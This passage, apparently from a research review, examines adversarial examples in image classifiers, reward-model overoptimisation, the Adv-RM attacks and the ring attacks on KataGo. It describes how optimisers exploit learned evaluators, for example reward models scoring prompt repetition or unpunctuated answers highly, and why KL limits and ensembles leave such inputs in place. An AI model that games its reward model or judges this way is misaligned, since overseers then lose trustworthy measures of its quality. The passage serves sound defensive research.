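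An invalid image isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, because its correct label has changed or no longer exists. But the other 1,902 images, nearly three-quarters of the failures, were still valid. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.5% and the estimated human score to 96.5%, still a gap of 17 percentage points.

The agreement between the predicted ceiling and the human score may be a coincidence. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the attacks targeted the network, so the human score doesn't measure how well people would withstand attacks designed to fool them. The ceiling also describes an ideal future network, and attacks on that network might produce a different share of invalid images. The share could well be larger, since Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary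 ones. The network also got about 630 test images wrong before any attack, so some of the 2,629 images were probably hard to label from the start.

### The region a network assigns to a class

Robust accuracy covers only inputs close to real images. Salvatore and colleagues instead studied all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class, wherever they lie. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the region for class $c$ is

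$$\{\,x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\},$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability the network gives to the class and $D$ is 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

To sample from this region, they started with random static and followed the gradient that raises the probability of the class. After each step, they moved any pixel value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. They stopped once the network's confidence passed 90%, and repeated the process to collect up to a million images.

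They then estimated the region's dimension in two ways. The first, the participation ratio, uses the variance $\lambda_j$ of the samples along each of their principal directions:

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Samples that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others have a ratio of 10. If the variance is 100 in one direction and 1 in each of 99 others, the ratio is only 3.9.

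The second method estimates the dimension by comparing each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. These two distances become more similar as the dimension rises. The method underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with it, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

| CIFAR-10, one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
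|---|---|---|
| Natural images | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust of 18 networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

These differences are larger than they look, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. With ten distinguishable settings in each direction, 20 dimensions allow $10^{20}$ images and 250 dimensions allow $10^{250}$. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap between networks and people "exponential misalignment" and propose it as the basic reason for adversarial examples.

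Across the 18 networks, higher robust accuracy was associated with lower dimension. But one network with a robust accuracy of 43% still had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class, and its samples were unrecognisable to people.

Recognisable samples came only from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. For a network with 71% robust accuracy, these classes were deer, dogs and horses, with participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140. The search produced no samples for two combinations of network and class, one of which was the horse class in Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

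In the most robust networks, the samples' main directions of variation matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance, so even the smaller regions are not slightly enlarged versions of the natural classes.

The results on ImageNet were similar. The regions of an ordinary ResNet-50 had participation ratios above 130,000, out of 150,528 dimensions, while the ratio for natural images was about 20. Samples from more robust networks began to show textures and parts of objects.

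Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which scores each match by cosine similarity. Real photographs score about 0.3 against a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", and static scores about 0.25. They searched for images scoring at least 0.6 and found them for both "a photo of a bedroom" and a caption of random letters. Both sets of images looked like static and had a participation ratio above 135,000.

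CLIP behaved much like people when Burgert and colleagues removed shape, texture or colour from photographs. Yet the static scored 0.6 for "a photo of a bedroom", about twice as high as real photographs usually score. Human-like behaviour on recognisable pictures is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves on other images. CLIP can also serve as a learned evaluator by scoring how well a picture fits a caption. Salvatore and colleagues don't discuss this use, but the static would be an adversarial input for such an evaluator.

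### From dimension to distance

To explain why a high-dimensional region should lead to adversarial examples, Salvatore and colleagues used a simplified model. The region is a solid ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, centred on a random point among the $D$-dimensional images. The average squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is then approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big(0,\; \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big)^2,$$

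where $R$ is the ellipsoid's typical radius (the root mean square of its semi-axes).

The 6 appears because the squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in $D-d$ directions, so each of those adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In its own $d$ directions, the random point typically lies $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre and the ellipsoid extends to $R$, so only the remaining $\sqrt{d/6} - R$ counts.

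If $D$ is 3,072 and $R$ is 16, the distance is about 22.6 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid, 21.7 for a 250-dimensional one and 6.7 for a 3,060-dimensional one.

The formula explains why larger regions should be closer, but not how close real adversarial examples are. A budget of 8/255 allows a total Euclidean change of at most 1.74, much less than the shortest of these distances. The formula also predicts that a region of 250 dimensions is almost as far away as one of 20, so it can't explain why the most robust networks still fail so often.

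Salvatore and colleagues also measured how far their search moved on real networks. The squared distance was close to zero for the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. Searches that started from real photographs moved slightly less far than those that started from static, and the networks ranked in the same order.

### What the dimension figures can and can't establish

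Dimension and robustness are only correlated across the 18 networks. Adversarial training also changes superposition and perhaps shape preference, so the smaller regions could be a by-product of whatever makes the networks robust. A stronger test would be to train a network specifically to have smaller regions and then attack it.

Nearly any static image is close to one that an ordinary network confidently assigns to whichever class the search targets, and the high dimension and the short distance both largely reflect this. The search moves so little before the network becomes confident that the samples are still nearly pure static, and a million images of pure static would have a participation ratio of about 3,060.

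Strictly speaking, every such region has all 3,072 dimensions, even for a perfect classifier, because confidence that varies continuously stays above 90% for some distance in every direction. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over those directions, so it can be low even though the region extends in all of them.

The 90% threshold also favours robust networks because they are less confident even on real photographs. Halving all the scores that a network converts into probabilities would not change its labels or robust accuracy, but it would shrink the region in which the network is over 90% confident.

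An attacker also only needs a wrong label to score higher than the right one, not to reach 90% confidence. This helps explain why attacks of length 1.74 or less can succeed on robust networks even when the search for a confident image moves a distance of about 24.

### Ambiguous images or a hidden mismatch

Bartoldson and colleagues' results could be evidence that networks are slowly approaching the point where only ambiguous images fool them. Salvatore and colleagues' results suggest that small perturbation budgets conceal a large mismatch between networks and people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested ImageNet classifiers trained at 4/255 and likewise reached the conclusion in its title.

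Both readings could be true because they concern different inputs. A future network could reach the 90% ceiling, failing at 8/255 only on images that people also misjudge, and still label static a "cat" with high confidence. Neither problem is solved yet, and people can still correctly label most of the attacked images that the best network misclassifies.

No single explanation fits all the remaining failures. Extra training images help, which suggests that many failures near real photographs come from a shortage of data. The convincing pictures of the wrong class fit the dimpled manifold model, in which deeper dimples push attacks along the manifold towards another class. The off-manifold account fits the confident labels given to static, because training provides no signal off the manifold.

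Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features can't be the only cause, because robust networks shrink the whole region instead of only ignoring particular features. A simple case supports them. If a network stops using a faint checkerboard pattern, its confidence no longer depends on that pattern, so the region becomes wider in that direction. To shrink the region, the network has to become less confident when an image looks unusual.

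The evidence is also mixed on whether making a network robust must reduce its accuracy. Wu and colleagues' transformer classified 95.76% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.78% for the ordinary network on the leaderboard, though the best ordinary networks do better. On ImageNet, Bunzel found that 30 adversarially trained networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design.

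None of these studies set out to test learned evaluators. For such evaluators, the mismatch matters most when an optimiser can move far from natural inputs, because robust accuracy doesn't reveal it. The robust network had 43% robust accuracy, compared with 0% for an ordinary network, yet for every class, a search starting from static still found images that the robust network confidently put in that class.

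## Evidence from reward models, automated judges and game-playing networks

The image results only suggest what might go wrong with learned evaluators. Experiments on reward models and Go programs test it directly.

### What changes when the output is a score

An evaluator outputs a score, so it has no fixed decision boundary. Its input is often text, and the optimiser isn't limited to small changes. People may also disagree about the correct score, whereas they agree on the label of the panda image.

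The off-manifold and superposition accounts apply to learned evaluators unchanged, because untrained directions and overlapping features don't depend on classes or on a limit on perturbation size. The linear account needs to be restated in terms of many minor traits of an answer instead of many pixels.

To apply the tilting explanation to an evaluator, it is natural to replace the deviation angle with the angle between the directions in which the evaluator's score and true quality rise fastest. At 81 degrees, an optimiser that follows the score gains only 16% as much quality per step as it would by following true quality. Beyond 90 degrees, it makes the answer worse. The non-robust features explanation also applies if we replace the small perturbation with any change the optimiser can make without improving the answer. The texture bias explanation applies only by analogy.

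### Reward models under optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true quality of a chatbot's answers changes as an optimiser pushes up a reward model's score. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those choices. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

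They tried two optimisers. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They measured the distance from the original chatbot by KL divergence, which is zero if both versions give every answer equally often and grows as they diverge. For best-of-$n$ it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ for its square root, and the gold score set to 0 at the start, the average gold score followed

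$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. For best-of-$n$, true quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000.

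Random errors in the reward model would not produce the fall in quality. Suppose the model's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting an answer that scores 4 points above average then raises quality by 2 points on average, and selecting one that scores 8 above raises it by 4. Quality keeps rising, at half the rate of the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed most of the fall to answers unlike those in the training data.

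The off-manifold account predicts this fall, but the non-robust features account also explains it. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to favor longer answers, because longer answers were better in training, and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. The sugar score for cake recipes failed in the same way.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. Superposition predicts this if the number of features in the task grows more slowly than the network's dimensions, but larger networks might also generalise better. More data also helped, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, but going through the same data four times made no difference to it. That counts against Haldar and colleagues' view that training stops too early, at least for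 these reward models, though their own experiment used 4,000 passes rather than four.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on ordinary test pairs hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. This counts somewhat against the accounts in which tests on ordinary inputs miss the problem. But they compared the models at best-of-1,000, where every candidate is still something the original chatbot would write. Ordinary tests may predict much less about how a reward model holds up when an optimiser moves further from the chatbot's usual responses.

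The gold model is also a trained network, so it may share errors with the smaller models. The experiment can't detect those errors because it treats the gold model's scores as correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their setup doesn't capture any difference between the labels and what people want.

### How much more data buys

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. Their theory treats the quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability $p$. After $M$ comparisons, and with a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in quality is at most

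$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ normal draws lies only about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average. If every response is relevant, using 500 times as much data, 300,000 comparisons instead of 600, raises this data limit on the gain by 37%, from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

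They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of 128 new prompts they drew 8,192 responses, then recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-$n$ reached. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the same model slightly better than the line in $\sqrt{\log M}$. The experiment therefore shows that returns diminish steeply, but it is only weak evidence for the square root.

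The theory is an extreme version of the off-manifold account, because in it a comparison provides information only about the responses being compared. Real reward models do generalise from one answer to another, but the formula still fits them. This suggests that, in the range tested, generalising doesn't remove the need for exponentially more data.

### Adversarially trained reward models

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write bad answers that a reward model scores highly. Their method, Adv-RM, searches for answers that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores very low. They compared it with swapping words for synonyms and with ordinary reinforcement learning run for too long. The table shows how often people preferred the answer that the reward model had scored lower.

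| Reward model | Synonym swaps | Over-long training | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 19.6% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13.2% | 23.6% | 83.0% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 17.9% | 17.7% | 78.9% |

Synonym swaps are the closest text equivalent of a small perturbation, and they mostly failed. In a separate test with a gold model, they never found an answer that the reward model rated above average and the gold model rated very low, while Adv-RM found one for all 128 test prompts. Resistance to small changes is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator has no other adversarial inputs, though the synonym attack was designed for older and weaker models.

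Each reward model had its own weakness. Skywork gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to some long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron to answers without punctuation. Human raters are unlikely to have favoured any of these answers, so the weaknesses look more like Nakkiran's "bugs", or behaviour in a region without training data, than patterns the reward models correctly learned from ratings.

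The attacks also transferred weakly or not at all. This is little evidence against shared non-robust features, because Adv-RM searches for answers that a second reward model scores low, so it tends to avoid errors the two models share. Nakkiran's attack also tended to avoid shared errors.

The test with the gold model gives clearer evidence because the target and the second reward model started from the same language model and were trained on the same data, in different random orders. Any weights that training left unchanged would be identical in both, apart from those in any newly added output layer, so they can't easily explain why the two disagreed so badly. Training must have made the models diverge on unfamiliar answers.

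Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these bad answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, Adv-RM no longer found successful attacks. Chatbots trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined. Accuracy on a standard benchmark rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%, whereas many image classifiers lost accuracy when they were made more robust.

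Training on the bad answers hardly raised the best quality that a chatbot reached, and adding many more than 1,000 of them made the results worse, perhaps because they were too alike. Adv-RM also can't detect errors that both reward models make, so its failure to find more adversarial inputs after two rounds doesn't show that none were left.

There is less evidence on length and style. Gao and colleagues saw optimised chatbots write very long answers where a short one would be better, but they didn't measure this. Bukharin and colleagues found that over-long training often produced good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Both observations fit the analogy with texture and the non-robust features explanation equally well.

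### Go programs

The rules of Go decide who wins, so there is no dispute about the correct score. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an attacker in Go also has few legal moves, and that playing well does not inherently conflict with being robust. If better training can remove adversarial inputs in any domain, it should therefore be able to do so in Go.

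KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning with a search that looks ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, even though human amateurs beat the attacker. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

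The ring attack was the second attack on KataGo. The first tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, and a hand-written rule stopped it completely. KataGo's developer responded to the ring attack by starting a small share of the training games from positions with rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others. One trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness.

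| Defence | New attack | Visits by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
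| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

Training the gift attacker took only 6% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, and the elongated ring took less than 5%. The defences did help, though. Each version of KataGo in the nine rounds usually beat all the earlier attackers, and the elongated ring won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work. The main difficulty is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

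KataGo's developer blames scarce data in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments. Rings rarely occur in self-play, but there are an enormous number of different ring fights, which vary in the size of the ring, the space inside it and the strength of the groups around it. An attacker needs to find only one kind that the network gets wrong. In an earlier discussion, *Go has been un-solved*, the developer suggested that the network had learned a simple local rule for judging whether stones are safe, and that the rule works in over 99.9% of cases.

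The off-manifold account predicts this pattern, including the new failures after each round of training. A rule that is nearly always right in ordinary games but that an opponent can exploit also fits the description of a non-robust feature. The two accounts are hard to separate here because the rule persists only because the data that would correct it are missing. Rarity may not explain every failure, though. ELF OpenGo, another strong program, often mishandled ladders, which *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes as a common pattern that beginners learn.

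The attack sometimes works on other programs too, which gives some support to a shared cause. Without further training, the original ring attacker won 6.1% of games against the program Leela Zero, 3.5% against ELF OpenGo and 2.5% against the vision transformer. Those rates are low, but the attacker plays so badly that it should have won almost no games. Similar self-play data could produce the same blind spot in four separately trained programs, whereas random leftover weights would not.

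The gift attack has a different cause. It exploits a rule against repeating earlier positions, which almost never affects the right move. KataGo's network receives this rule as an input, but the developer found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the rule changes. The network had apparently learned to ignore an input that rarely matters. An evaluator that gave zero weight to invented citations would fail in the same way.

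### Inside an evaluator

Few studies look for the mechanism inside an evaluator. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differ by one stone, which determines whether a ring is complete. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. Adversarial training changed those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. These results locate the error but don't explain why the channels respond as they do.

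For reward models there is even less. *SAFER* (2025), which applies sparse autoencoders to them, notes that earlier work of this kind mostly studied text generation. *reward-lens* (2026), a set of software tools, includes a calculation that could test the superposition account. A reward model's score is usually $w \cdot x$, where $x$ is the last layer's output and $w$ a fixed list of weights. If an autoencoder rebuilds $x$ from features with directions $d_i$ and activations $f_i$, then

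$$w \cdot x \approx \text{constant} + \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i).$$

Each term is one feature's contribution to the score. Superposition predicts that adversarial answers gain most of their points from many features that are unrelated to quality but overlap slightly with $w$. The off-manifold account predicts that much of the gain would be missing from the sum, because an autoencoder trained on ordinary answers has no features for unfamiliar ones. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, and it would be imperfect because autoencoders leave some of the score unexplained even on ordinary answers.

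### Limited search, several evaluators and abstention

The simplest precaution with an imperfect evaluator is to optimise less against it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on true quality as stopping early. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Limiting the KL divergence from the original chatbot leaves every adversarial input in place and only makes the search less likely to reach one. Suppose the chatbot gives a certain kind of bad answer once in a billion tries, and the reward model scores it very highly. Sampling 60,000 answers and keeping the one with the highest score gives a KL divergence of 10, and returns the bad answer at most about once in 17,000 tries. But a chatbot that gives the bad answer half the time, and otherwise behaves as before, has a KL divergence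 of only 9.7. A limit that is safe for one optimiser may therefore not be safe for another.

More search improves KataGo's defense in Go, but slowly. The original ring attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

Using several evaluators works as long as they make different mistakes. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models and measured how their disagreement correlated with the gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary answers, where disagreement was almost unrelated to quality, and −0.70 on the answers that Adv-RM found. Disagreement can therefore help detect some adversarial inputs, though Adv-RM had selected these answers for disagreement. Earlier work that they cite found that groups of reward models slow the exploitation of errors but don't prevent it. Automated judges are also an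 imperfect check, because they sometimes approve answers that people can see are bad.

Of these remedies, only abstaining on unfamiliar inputs could in principle eliminate adversarial inputs entirely. An adversarial input has to score much higher than it deserves, so an evaluator that gave every unfamiliar input a low score and scored the rest correctly would have none. An evaluator that gave every answer the lowest possible score would also have none, so the difficulty is to abstain without making the evaluator useless.

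In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the effect is milder, and quality levels off under optimisation but doesn't fall. Their ideal evaluator scores each response at its expected quality given the comparisons, so a response it knows nothing about gets an average score. An optimiser therefore can't gain by moving to unfamiliar responses, and the average true score equals the average predicted score however strongly it optimises.

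Real reward models don't behave this way, and making them do so requires a reliable test for unfamiliar inputs. If that test is another trained network, an optimiser can search for inputs that fool both. Familiarity is also hard to define for text, because an adversarial answer may just combine common traits in a new way, as most good long answers do.
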